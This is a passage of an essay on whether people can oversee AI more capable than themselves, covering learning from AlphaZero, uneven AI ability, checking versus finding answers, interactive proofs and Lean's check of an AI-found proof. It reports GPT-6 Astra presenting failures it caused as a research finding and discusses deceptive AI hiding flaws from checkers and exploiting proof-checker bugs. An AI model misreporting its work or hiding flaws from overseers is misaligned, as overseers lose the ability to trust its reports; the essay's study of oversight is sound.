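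So splitting an argument relaxes the time limit when the argument has the right structure and there are enough trustworthy helpers, some of which might be AI systems, but it does not affect an absolute limit. As Deutsch says, any computation can be split into steps simple enough for a person, but those steps are operations on symbols. If the argument depended on a concept humans cannot grasp, carrying out those steps would not give them that concept.

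### Can people learn what the AI knows?

Yudkowsky expects advanced AI systems to be alien and to know many things about the world that humans don't. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano replies that this is very unclear and that Yudkowsky's confidence is unjustified. An AI might understand much the same things as people do, slightly better, or it might understand less and make up for it with speed. Christiano also thinks it quite possible that AI systems will build most of their scientific knowledge through explicit reasoning and inquiry, much as human scientists do. If so, overseers will mainly lack the time and training to follow the reasoning.

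People normally learn from someone who already has the knowledge, but the only possible teacher of what a superhuman AI knows may be the AI itself. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried using AlphaZero as the teacher. This Google DeepMind program reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, without studying human games.

They looked inside AlphaZero's neural network for patterns of activity that went with particular plans, and treated each pattern as a concept. They kept a concept only if it contained information present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human ones, and if it could be taught. To test whether it could be taught, they checked whether another AI that didn't know the concept chose better moves after studying examples. They then selected chess positions that illustrated each remaining concept.

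Four grandmasters took part, three of them rated between 2700 and 2800, a level only a few dozen players in the world reach. They first tried to find the best move in a set of positions. Next they saw the same positions with AlphaZero's move and its calculated continuation. Finally they tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. Each grandmaster saw 36 or 48 puzzles over the three phases, so the percentages that Schut and colleagues report are based on 12 or 16 puzzles per phase.

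| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 16 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) | 6 |

All four grandmasters improved, and their combined score rose from 13 to 24 out of 52 puzzles. The numbers are small, and the fourth grandmaster gained only one puzzle. No comparison group practised without AlphaZero's help, and the later puzzles might have been easier. Answers counted as correct if they matched what AlphaZero had played, so the scores measure agreement with the AI.

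In one position, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, to provoke a pawn move that would weaken Black's position, and then retreated it. After seeing the calculation, the grandmaster called the idea clever and explained what was wrong with the pawn move. The grandmaster could follow the reasons for a decision they had failed to produce, and the argument's first premise is true only if that is impossible.

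Teaching didn't always work. On a concept that involved playing for space while behind in material, one grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move in one position before the teaching but rejected it in another afterwards. Schut and colleagues conclude that the player probably didn't learn the concept, and suggest that it may be inherently difficult or need more examples. They had already excluded concepts that their other AI couldn't learn, and had picked grandmasters partly because AlphaZero's ideas might lie just beyond what such players could reach alone. The experiment shows that the best humans can learn some superhuman knowledge, but it doesn't measure how much.

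Go provides evidence on a much larger scale. Minkyu Shin and colleagues, in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professional players made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman Go program to rate each move against the alternatives. The professionals' moves improved significantly after AlphaGo defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Players also made moves not seen in earlier games more often, and these novel moves tended to be better than before.

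As in the chess study, an AI graded the play. Some of the improvement may also come from memorised openings, and a player can memorise a move without knowing why it is good. Still, professionals were playing better within a few years of a superhuman program appearing, even though people had already studied the game for more than two thousand years, whereas ants don't improve at anything by watching humans.

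### Uneven ability in 2026

Even in Go, an AI can be superhuman in nearly all the positions that come up in ordinary play and still lose to a human in others. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Its games revealed that KataGo could misjudge the safety of its own stones when they formed a large ring. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a co-author of the paper, learned to exploit this weakness and beat KataGo in 14 games out of 15 without a computer's help.

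Differences between domains matter more for oversight. AI's lead is clearest in mathematics, where it has helped solve long-open problems. In its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, OpenAI reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. The model is not as far ahead in other domains. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which scored 167.

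Epoch has also tried AI on its own staff's work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and marked the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. They did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones that call for judgement. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it gave them too little room to write their answers, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

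Newer models did not close the gap. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the employee standard on any task. Those two roughly tie on the index, but GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2 on the real work. The models tended to rely on their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans, which suggests that Epoch's staff are still useful as judges.

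Other tests of professional work had similar results. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (2026) compares AI with paid freelancers on projects such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The best model matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of the projects. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked AI agents to discover a machine-learning technique as good as one in a recent paper the agents had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

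In forecasting, people and AI are about level. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus between ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI bots. The professionals finished ahead by 0.26 points per question, a difference so small that chance could easily explain it ($p = 0.935$). Four of the ten professionals each beat every bot. The Forecasting Research Institute (2026), in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, came to a similar conclusion from another test, which compared AI with superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting events.

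These results make the argument's second premise, that a superhuman AI's reasoning exceeds every human's competence, harder to apply to actual systems. A model can be superhuman at proving theorems and worse than an ordinary employee at deciding which result belongs in the summary. An overseer working with the same AI may therefore face a wide capability gap on one task and none on another.

Average scores are only a rough guide to what overseers can judge, however. The forecasters could match the bots overall and still be unable to understand some of the bots' best predictions. Conversely, the AI could outperform a person on a task because it makes fewer careless mistakes, and the person might still follow everything it does. The scores do show that competent people can still spot an AI's mistakes from their own knowledge on many tasks. In the failed pilot experiment, for example, an experienced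 researcher who sees that a fifth of the answers are missing will want to know why before drawing conclusions.

### Why an uneven gap is only a partial answer

Real decisions span several domains. The grid schedule involves electrical engineering, weather, labour law and the price of electricity, and an engineer who knows more than the AI about three of these may miss an error in the fourth. Organisations deal with this by dividing oversight among several people. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe oversight in which an operator watches individual outputs, a specialist reviews borderline cases and developers study the system's behaviour over time. This brings in expertise that no single overseer has, but it can leave nobody to judge how the parts fit together. If the AI delays a repair to save money because it expects a mild winter, a meteorologist can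 assess the forecast and an accountant can assess the saving, but judging whether the saving justifies the risk takes someone who understands both.

An AI with very broad knowledge may have its greatest advantage in these combinations. Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, gives an example in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026). He asked Claude Fable 5.2 to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, with 6,000 pages of reading. The model did the research, wrote about each of 35 major works and built a website, which Mollick thinks would have taken people months. Mollick was still the better judge of taste. He could tell at once that the first version was joyless, and told the model to fix it. But he wanted help checking the full range of the scholarship, so he used other AI systems as well as checking the site himself. He found no serious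 errors.

The gap could also be uneven but positive in every domain, meaning that the AI is more competent than the overseer in all of them, by different amounts. The evidence from 2026 shows that the gap varies by domain and is zero or negative in some. This does not rule out the gap later becoming positive in every domain, at different times and by different amounts.

AI systems are catching up with people in several areas where they were behind. According to Wilson, the bots trailed the professional forecasters by 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer 2026. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best humans on social and political questions, and withdrew the claim a year later in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). The best agent on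 the Center for AI Safety's freelance test managed 2.5% of the projects when the test was released and manages 15.8% now. Hong and colleagues had to remove one task, making a basic chart, from their evaluation because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first try. Christiano, despite his disagreements with Yudkowsky, also expects AI systems to end up "wildly superhuman" and sees no strong technical obstacle around the human level.

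An AI that matches the best humans at a task won't necessarily pull far ahead, because some tasks have a ceiling. Perfect play at tic-tac-toe can't be improved on, for example, and no forecaster can do better than 50% on a fair coin. If good forecasters already see most of what is predictable about the events in the Metaculus contest, the bots may overtake the professionals but stay only slightly ahead. Two nearly level seasons are too little evidence to tell whether that will happen. But it would be rash to assume that engineering, strategy or scientific research has a ceiling just above the best humans.

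Finally, $g_d$ can grow because $h_d$ falls. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article, argues that people need practice to stay competent at oversight, and that AI is now doing the work that gave them this practice. A lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI may lose the ability to notice a missing clause, which comes from drafting hundreds of contracts. People will also give a more capable system more of the work, so their skill may decline fastest where the AI is best. The article has a plausible mechanism but little direct evidence of lost skill. Its main figure is an error rate of about 55% in flight-simulator studies, where pilots missed problems or followed faulty prompts although they had the information to catch the mistake. That shows excessive trust in a machine, which can affect even a pilot whose skills are intact.

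Better evidence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced an AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these examinations beforehand and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so a change in patients or workload may account for part of the drop. If the AI caused most of it, a few months were enough to make these doctors noticeably worse at the task they would need to perform to catch its mistakes.

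The Go professionals also worked with a superior AI, and they got better. A likely reason is that they never delegated the game. Tournament rules forbid help from a program, so professionals must still choose every move themselves and can study the AI's analysis only before or after a game. The World Economic Forum article similarly recommends that overseers regularly practice without the system, as pilots have to fly without the autopilot. For the grid company, this would mean paying an engineer to draw up schedules it will probably never use and compare them with the AI's. She would keep her skill and might pick up some of the AI's ideas, but she would need time to absorb them before a better AI replaced the one she was learning from.

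## Is checking an answer easier than finding it?

An engineer who has left the grid's maintenance schedules to an AI for years may no longer be able to draw one up. That matters less if she can still tell a good schedule from a bad one. Many people assume she could, because checking an answer seems easier than finding it. The chess beginner, for example, could confirm a checkmate they might never have found. If every task were like that, an overseer could be much worse than an AI at producing decisions and still judge the AI's decisions on their merits.

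### Problems whose solutions are quick to check

Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much work problems take, makes this idea precise. Suppose the grid company must schedule 40 outages over 52 weeks. There are $52^{40}$ possible calendars, or roughly $4 \times 10^{68}$, so no computer could try them all. But a program can check a single calendar quickly. It compares each pair of outages for clashes, which takes $40 \times 39 / 2 = 780$ comparisons, and then adds up the remaining generating capacity in each week.

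This puts the problem in a class called NP. A yes-or-no question belongs to NP if, whenever the answer is "yes", some evidence for it can be checked quickly by a computer. Here the question is whether any calendar meets all the constraints, and the evidence is a calendar that does. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube.

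The class P contains the questions that a computer can answer quickly without any evidence. Everything in P is also in NP, because a checker can ignore the evidence and answer the question itself. As of December 2026, no one had proved whether everything in NP is also in P. Most complexity theorists believe that some questions in NP are not in P.

If P equalled NP, any answer that was quick to check would also be quick to find, and checking would have no fundamental advantage on these problems. If they differ, some problems have answers that are quick to check but that no method can find quickly. Even then, we can conclude only a little about oversight. The theory describes how the hardest cases behave as a problem grows, so it doesn't show whether the grid company's schedule for next year is hard to find. A method also counts as "quick" if its number of steps grows with the fiftieth power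 of the problem's size, although no computer could finish that many steps for a problem of any interest.

The definition of NP also guarantees a short, checkable proof only for "yes" answers. One good calendar proves that a good calendar exists. But if the AI reports that no calendar carries less risk than the one it proposed, there may be no short proof of that, and the engineer will find it much harder to confirm than that the calendar breaks no rules.

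### Wentworth's objection

The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks people have drawn the wrong lesson from NP. The class includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it can't be evidence that solutions are easy to check in general. At most, it shows that checking is easier than finding for these problems.

His counterexample is about whether a computer program *halts*, meaning that it eventually stops instead of running forever. It's easy to write a program that halts, such as one that prints a word and stops. But no method can decide, for every program, whether it halts. Suppose some program $H$ could. Then a programmer could write another program, $D$, that runs $H$ on $D$'s own code. $D$ would then run forever if $H$ predicted that $D$ halts, and stop if $H$ predicted that $D$ runs forever. Either way, $H$ would be wrong about $D$, so $H$ can't exist.

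The comparison is a little unfair, because the writer has to produce only one program while the checker has to handle every program. The writer's program is easy to check, since a program with no loops obviously halts. Large products of exactly two primes make a better example. A computer can make one in well under a second by choosing two primes of a few hundred digits each and multiplying them. Someone who sees only the product would normally have to factor it to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors, which would take far longer than a lifetime with the standard methods.

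But checking becomes easy if the person who made the number reveals the two primes. The checker then only has to multiply them and run a quick test that each is prime. So the ease of checking depends heavily on what comes with the answer. The engineer can check a superhuman AI's schedule much more easily if the AI also supplies the forecasts and load calculations behind it.

According to one general argument, checking an answer can never be harder than finding it, because the checker can always repeat the finder's work and compare the results. The argument is sound, but it doesn't help an overseer who lacks the time or ability to repeat what the AI did.

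### Sending back what she can't check

Paul Christiano replied to Wentworth that an overseer doesn't have to judge every possible answer. Suppose someone asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one that is 6.000001 inches tall. They would need very precise instruments, and a definition of "tall", to decide whether it qualifies, but they could ask for a taller pile instead. Similarly, someone who asks for a program that halts might get one that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic and stops only if it finds one. They could then ask for a program that obviously halts.

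This is a strong reply to the halting example. The overseer now needs the AI to be able to find a good answer that she can check, rather than a method that works on every answer. The grid AI might replace an intricate schedule with a simpler one that costs slightly more but has safety margins she can confirm. The drawback of the policy is that she loses whatever advantages the intricate schedule had.

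Refusal protects her only from answers that she knows she can't check. Wentworth worries more about answers that she believes she has checked. Something trying to deceive her will look for flaws that get past both her and any formal test. Christiano expects that somebody else could then point out the trick, and she would see that the program didn't obviously halt after all. It may be very hard to tell whether software has a security hole, but it is usually easy to confirm a correct report of one. The overseer could therefore use other AI systems to look for flaws, an idea behind methods such as debate.

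One test of this is a competition for underhanded code, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in programs that look innocent. Christiano looked at some of the entries and found that a layperson could recognise the attack fairly quickly once somebody had pointed it out. Wentworth cited jury trials as a counterexample. Juries are notoriously unreliable, he argued, so there must be cases in which one lawyer correctly exposes a flaw in the other's reasoning and an ordinary juror can't tell. Another participant objected that juries might go wrong for other reasons. The underhanded code is also weak evidence of what a superhuman AI could hide, because human programmers wrote it.

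Wentworth also argued that the lack of known examples of unrecognisable flaws is weak evidence that they are rare, because nobody would notice one. Christiano answered that people can study flaws of increasing difficulty to see whether some take ten or a hundred hours to confirm. In software, they can also settle disputes by experiment. If Alice reports a vulnerability and Bob can't follow her explanation, she can show him by breaking into the system. This works however clever Alice is, but only for flaws that somebody has found. Confirming and fixing a hundred reported holes doesn't show that none remain. Likewise, the engineer can prove a schedule unsafe by finding one overloaded line, but proving it safe requires ruling out every way it could fail.

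### Research practice and hidden defects

Christiano's view rests more on experience than on complexity theory. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he rejects Yudkowsky's claim that people couldn't check an AI's plan for a pivotal act. He says the claim fits badly with research and development, where "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". In his own field, theoretical computer science, a mediocre researcher can recognise an important new idea that they couldn't have come up with. He also argues that checking that general relativity explains the existing observations is far easier than inventing it, and that running experiments to see whether a quantum computer works is much easier than building one. He thinks the same is true of philosophy and forecasting, though he admits that the evidence there is less objective.

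Several of these examples include help for the checker. Christiano says software is easier to check than to write if the checker can use it, ask its author for clear explanations and have the author write good tests. He says checking a machine-learning paper often requires more than the paper itself, such as the code or somebody else's replication.

Wentworth's examples are about defects that people don't know to look for. Someone can tell at once that a chair is comfortable but may not notice that it puts their neck at an awkward angle to the screen. When their neck hurts hours later, they have to investigate to find out why. Or suppose that a hundred workers each make one part of an expensive product that fails if any part is faulty. If it fails, the worker who made one of the connectors still can't tell whether the connector was to blame. Similarly, a company that pays a contractor for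 software can see that the program runs, but not whether it is secure or whether another programmer could modify it next year. The company could in principle write an exact specification and have a computer prove that the code meets it, but Wentworth says that writing the specification often takes as much work as writing the code.

He also considers choosing a refrigerator. Nobody can write down an exact test for whether a given model is the best one for their own long-term values, so he classes the problem as outside NP. One reader pointed out that it isn't a computational problem at all until somebody states it precisely. The reader's description is better because it makes the difficulty clearer. A faster computer won't help a buyer who can't say what the test is. For the grid company, whether two outages clash is an exact question, but whether a cheaper schedule is worth a slightly higher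 risk of a winter blackout is more like choosing the refrigerator.

These examples don't refute Christiano, because he can agree that every product has properties that are hard to check and still think a buyer does better by checking what they can than by making everything at home. A person who has never made a water bottle can tell whether one leaks. But Wentworth's list shows that "checking" can mean testing the easy properties and hoping the others are fine.

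How much that matters depends on how many missed errors the overseer can tolerate. Christiano had said that reviewing a scientific paper is easier than writing one, and that investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. Wentworth replied that this is true only because nobody expects reviewers or investigators to catch everything. If missing one error in a paper meant a death sentence, he said, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano answered that nobody would then be competent to write papers either, and that delegation needs only a meaningful chance of catching fraud. That seems right for most work, since a reasonable chance of getting caught deters cheating and people can correct missed mistakes later. It is less reassuring where one missed error would do irreversible harm.

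### How long would it take to vet an AI's textbook?

Yudkowsky has such errors in mind. He and Nate Soares, who also works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, repeat the claim in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to their book on the dangers of superintelligence. They argue that people can't tell which proposed solutions to the alignment problem are right. They say that solving it seems to require great skill, and that scientists have made little progress in seventy years towards understanding intelligence well enough to do so.

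Slow progress on alignment is evidence that the problem is hard to solve, but it isn't direct evidence that people would fail to recognise a solution. Physicists took centuries to arrive at general relativity, yet they could test it against eclipses and the orbit of Mercury. Yudkowsky thinks alignment is different because nobody would survive if a method failed its decisive test.

Yudkowsky had imagined a textbook from a hundred years in the future that contained all the simple ideas that make AI safe in practice. In a discussion under his *AGI Ruin*, a reader asked him to suppose that the least intelligent AI capable of writing this book had spent a year writing one. The reader then asked how many "Yudkowsky-years", or years of Yudkowsky's own work, it would take to establish that following the book wouldn't kill everyone. Yudkowsky replied "Infinite?" and suggested that it couldn't be done.

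Yudkowsky gave a more detailed answer for a text written by evil clones of himself. If they wanted to lead him to one particular wrong conclusion, such as a design that would give them the universe, he thought he could perhaps detect this if they had spent a combined 200 years on the text, but not 200,000. If any lethal mistake would satisfy them, he doubted he could become even 90% confident that the text was safe, at least without spending as long on it as they had.

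That last estimate implies that checking is no easier than finding in this case. It is a guess about a task nobody has tried, but there is a good reason for it. The clones can put all their effort into hiding one flaw, while the reader has to spread theirs over the whole book. An honest AI would change the task a great deal, because it would help look for its own mistakes. The reader would still have to catch any it missed.

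### Checking a billion multiplications with sixty million

Some checks work even against an opponent who knows the checker's method. The computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published one of the simplest in 1977. It tests the product of two matrices, which are square grids of numbers. Suppose an AI is given two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices, $A$ and $B$, and claims that their product is a matrix $C$. Computing $AB$ by the schoolbook method takes a billion multiplications, because each of its million entries is a sum of 1,000 products.

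The checker tosses a coin 1,000 times to make a random list $t$ of zeros and ones. They multiply $B$ by $t$, multiply $A$ by the result, and compare this with $C$ multiplied by $t$. If $AB = C$, the two lists must agree, so any difference between them means the AI's answer is wrong.

A small example shows how an error can slip through one test:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \quad B = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 6 \\ 7 & 8 \end{pmatrix}, \quad C = \begin{pmatrix} 19 & 22 \\ 43 & 51 \end{pmatrix}.$$

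The last entry of $C$ should be 50. With $t = (1, 1)$, the checker finds that $Bt = (11, 15)$ and $A(Bt) = (41, 93)$, but $Ct = (41, 94)$, which exposes the mistake. With $t = (1, 0)$, both $A(Bt)$ and $Ct$ equal $(19, 43)$, so the wrong answer passes. The test catches this error whenever the second coin toss gives a one, which happens half the time.

A wrong answer of any size passes one test with probability at most $1/2$. Let $D = AB - C$ be the matrix of errors. If $C$ is wrong, $D$ has a nonzero entry in some row $j$ and column $k$. Suppose the checker has tossed every coin except the $k$th. The $j$th number in $Dt$ will be a fixed sum $s$ if the last toss gives a zero, or $s + D_{jk}$ if it gives a one. These values differ, so at most one of them is zero, and at least one result of the last toss reveals the error.

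A wrong answer has a chance of at most $(1/2)^{20}$, or 1 in 1,048,576, of passing twenty independent tests. Each test multiplies a matrix by a list of numbers three times, and each time takes a million multiplications. Twenty tests therefore take $20 \times 3 \times 10^6$, or 60 million, multiplications, compared with a billion to work out the matrix product.

The guarantee holds however the AI found $C$, even if the AI is trying to cheat, as long as it can't predict the coin tosses. If it knew all twenty lists in advance, it could construct a wrong matrix that passed every test. The checker needs to understand why the test works, but can judge the answer without trusting the AI or knowing how it did the multiplication.

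### One fault among a hundred requirements

Random sampling does much worse on a schedule. Suppose a maintenance schedule has to meet 100 written requirements and breaks exactly one. The engineer picks a requirement at random, checks it, and picks again from the full list. Each draw misses the fault with probability 0.99, so to have a 95% chance of finding it she needs enough draws $n$ that

$$0.99^n \le 0.05, \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1.$$

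That comes to 299 draws, about three times the work of reading all 100 requirements once. If she never picked the same requirement twice, she would still have to check 95 of them. If she drew from the full list each time, she would need 1,375 draws to match the one-in-a-million standard.

The matrix test takes much less work because every test involves every entry. An error in a single entry of $C$ changes the result for half of all possible lists, wherever the error is. In the schedule, a draw reveals a broken requirement only if it picks that requirement. Sampling is therefore useful when faults are common, but it is a poor defence against an AI that has hidden a single flaw. If ten of the requirements were broken, 29 draws would give the engineer a 95% chance of finding at least one.

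Computer scientists can sometimes make an isolated fault easier to catch. The PCP theorem, a result from the early 1990s, lets them rewrite the evidence for any question in NP so that a false claim creates errors throughout it. A checker who reads only a small, fixed number of randomly chosen symbols then has at least an even chance of catching the falsehood, however long the evidence is. This would be valuable with a hundred million requirements, but with only a hundred, the engineer would do better to read them all. Rewriting the evidence also wouldn't help with a requirement that nobody wrote down.

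### Proof by questioning

A checker who can ask questions can verify more than one who only reads. For example, a man with red-green colour blindness can test a friend's claim that two balls, which look identical to him, are different colours. He holds them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks his friend whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour and otherwise identical, the friend could only guess, and the chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is less than one in a million. Twenty correct answers therefore give the man excellent grounds to believe in a difference he can't see.

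This is an *interactive proof*, an idea that Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in the 1980s. A powerful *prover* tries to convince a weaker *verifier* of a claim. The verifier should accept true claims from an honest prover (completeness) and almost always reject false claims, whatever the prover tries (soundness).

In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that interactive proofs cover a class of problems that most theorists believe is much larger than NP. One such problem is whether White can force a win within a number of moves proportional to the board's size, in versions of chess played on a board of any size. In principle, a superhuman program could convince a beginner that a puzzling queen sacrifice wins. The beginner would do some algebra with random numbers and still not know why the sacrifice was good. In practice, the standard method requires the prover to account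 for every possible line of play, which is far beyond any real chess program. The method also needs an exact claim, such as "White can force checkmate", rather than a vague one, such as "This schedule is sensible".

### Checkers who make mistakes

The verifier in this theory is an algorithm that never makes mistakes. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) adapts the theory to a person questioning a language model. The claim stays fixed throughout the review. In each round, the person asks for some detail and checks it. They reject the claim as soon as one check fails, or if they run out of rounds before gathering enough evidence. Questions that only ask for clarification can guide the next check but don't count as evidence.

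Two numbers determine how much a passed check is worth. The first, $q$, is the highest probability with which a false claim could pass if the person does the check correctly. For the matrix test it is $1/2$. The second, $c$, is the lowest probability that the person does it correctly. A false claim fails if the person makes no slip and the check exposes the falsehood, which happens with probability at least $c(1 - q)$. So it passes with probability at most

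$$\bar{q} = 1 - c(1 - q).$$

The person keeps a running score that starts at 1 and divides it by $\bar{q}$ after every pass. They accept the claim when the score reaches $1/\delta$, where $\delta$ is the risk they are willing to take of accepting a false claim. If $\delta$ is 5%, the score has to reach 20.

Zhang and colleagues prove a bound for each kind of error. A false claim is accepted with probability at most $\delta$, however the language model adapts its answers. Similarly, a gambler who enters a fair casino with £1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever holding £20. When the claim is false, the score can't rise on average, so it rarely gets high enough for acceptance. A true claim is accepted with probability at least $(ac)^K$, where $K$ is the number of rounds needed and $a$ is the lowest probability that an honest model gives an adequate answer in any round. In the general version,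 $a$ and $c$ can change from round to round.

The bounds pull in opposite directions, because every extra check gives a true claim another chance to fail. For the matrix test, with $\delta$ at 5% and a model that always answers adequately, they work out as follows:

| Chance of doing each check correctly | Checks needed | False claim accepted, at most | True claim accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
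| 100% | 5 | 3.1% | 100% |
| 99% | 5 | 3.3% | 95.1% |
| 90% | 6 | 2.8% | 53.1% |

Someone who makes a mistake in one check out of ten is still unlikely to accept a false product, but the theory guarantees only slightly more than a 50% chance that they will accept a correct one. The actual chance may be higher, since some mistakes don't lead them to reject a correct answer.

The schedule with 100 requirements does far worse. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a person who does 90% of checks correctly would need 332 passes in a row, even if every round drew a requirement at random. If only one round in five drew a requirement at random and the rest followed up on the conversation, the number would be 1,663. The follow-up questions might well find faults, but the calculation doesn't count them because nobody can say in advance how likely they are to find any.

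Breaking a review into small checks can help when the whole job is too demanding. In one calculation, a person uses a calculating tool to check the product of two 20 by 20 matrices. Five random tests keep the risk of accepting a wrong answer below 3.3%. If the person works out the entire product instead, a slip is more likely and the bound rises to 6.2%. These figures depend on assumptions about how mentally taxing each job is. When Zhang and colleagues halve the assumed burden of working out the product, the bound for that method falls to 3.4%, and both methods meet a 5% target.

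Nobody has measured these burdens. The paper's experiments used a second, smaller language model instead of human checkers. It questioned the first model and decided whether to accept its answer, but didn't follow the prescribed checks or keep a score. When Claude Haiku 4.5 checked Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 198 difficult science questions, the answers it accepted without revision were right 93.5% of the time, compared with 51.1% for the rest. When Sonnet was instructed to defend wrong answers, Haiku accepted 6% to 9% of them. But on a harder exam of 513 questions, Haiku accepted 32% of the answers that were initially wrong and only 25% of those that were initially right. Its approval on that exam was no sign that an answer was correct, perhaps because it lacked the knowledge to ask about the parts that mattered.

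For human overseers, $c$ is the number most in doubt. It has to hold for every answer the model might give, including an accurate one laid out to confuse the person checking it, so an average success rate across many people wouldn't establish it. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some bad arguments, but they disagreed widely about individual steps, and their combined verdict was unreliable.

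## What do people know when a computer has checked a proof that nobody has followed?

People make mistakes when they check long proofs by hand, and mathematicians can now give most of that work to a *proof assistant*, a program that checks a proof one step at a time. In November 2026, a proof assistant called Lean accepted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been unable to prove since 1859. A mathematician had found the proof with an AI, and nobody had read the whole proof. This is the clearest case so far of people having good reason to accept an AI's result that no human had been able to produce.

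### How Lean checks a proof

Consider the claim that the square of an even number is even. "Even" means "twice some whole number", so if $n$ is even, there is a whole number $k$ with $n = 2k$. Then

$$n^2 = (2k)^2 = 2(2k^2),$$

which is twice the whole number $2k^2$. To check this in Lean, a mathematician writes the definition, the claim and the steps in Lean's programming language. The program confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. It tests, for example, whether an earlier theorem allows the rearrangement and whether the last expression fits the definition of "even". It doesn't need to know why anyone would think of $2k^2$.

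A small program inside Lean, called the *kernel*, checks the proofs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that no proof counts until the kernel has checked it. The kernel treats a proof the same way whether its author had a brilliant idea or tried a billion things at random. People therefore don't have to trust the author, but they do have to trust the kernel.

That became harder in 2026, when AI models got very good at finding bugs and people used them to find several in Lean's kernel and similar programs. Such a bug might make the program accept a false theorem. Some people worried that an AI told to prove something difficult would exploit a bug instead, although Breitner has never seen an AI agent try this unless someone asked it to.

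Lean's developers already advised people to run important proofs through several checkers written by different programmers, because these are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner then supervised Claude, Anthropic's AI, as it wrote a new checker called con-leche and a proof that con-leche can't accept a false theorem if standard set theory is consistent. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) warns that a fault in the software that runs con-leche could still cause an error, so Breitner also had AI translate con-leche into a second programming language.

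Using an AI's checker on an AI's proof is somewhat circular. But Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, and people can also run the older checkers.

### Seventeen million lines in a day

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, which begins as the sum

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \cdots$$

and which mathematicians extend to complex numbers. It equals zero at $-2$, $-4$, $-6$ and so on. Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part $\tfrac{1}{2}$, which would put tight limits on how irregularly the prime numbers are spread.

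Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November without an ordinary paper. According to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, Alpöge published it as 17 million lines of Lean and put its length at more than 250,000 pages. Someone who read one line per second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to finish.

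The maintainers of Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, gives four reasons for their confidence: experts had vetted the formal statement, dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that the code proved exactly that statement, and several checkers had accepted the proof. They ran the checkers on an inert copy so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

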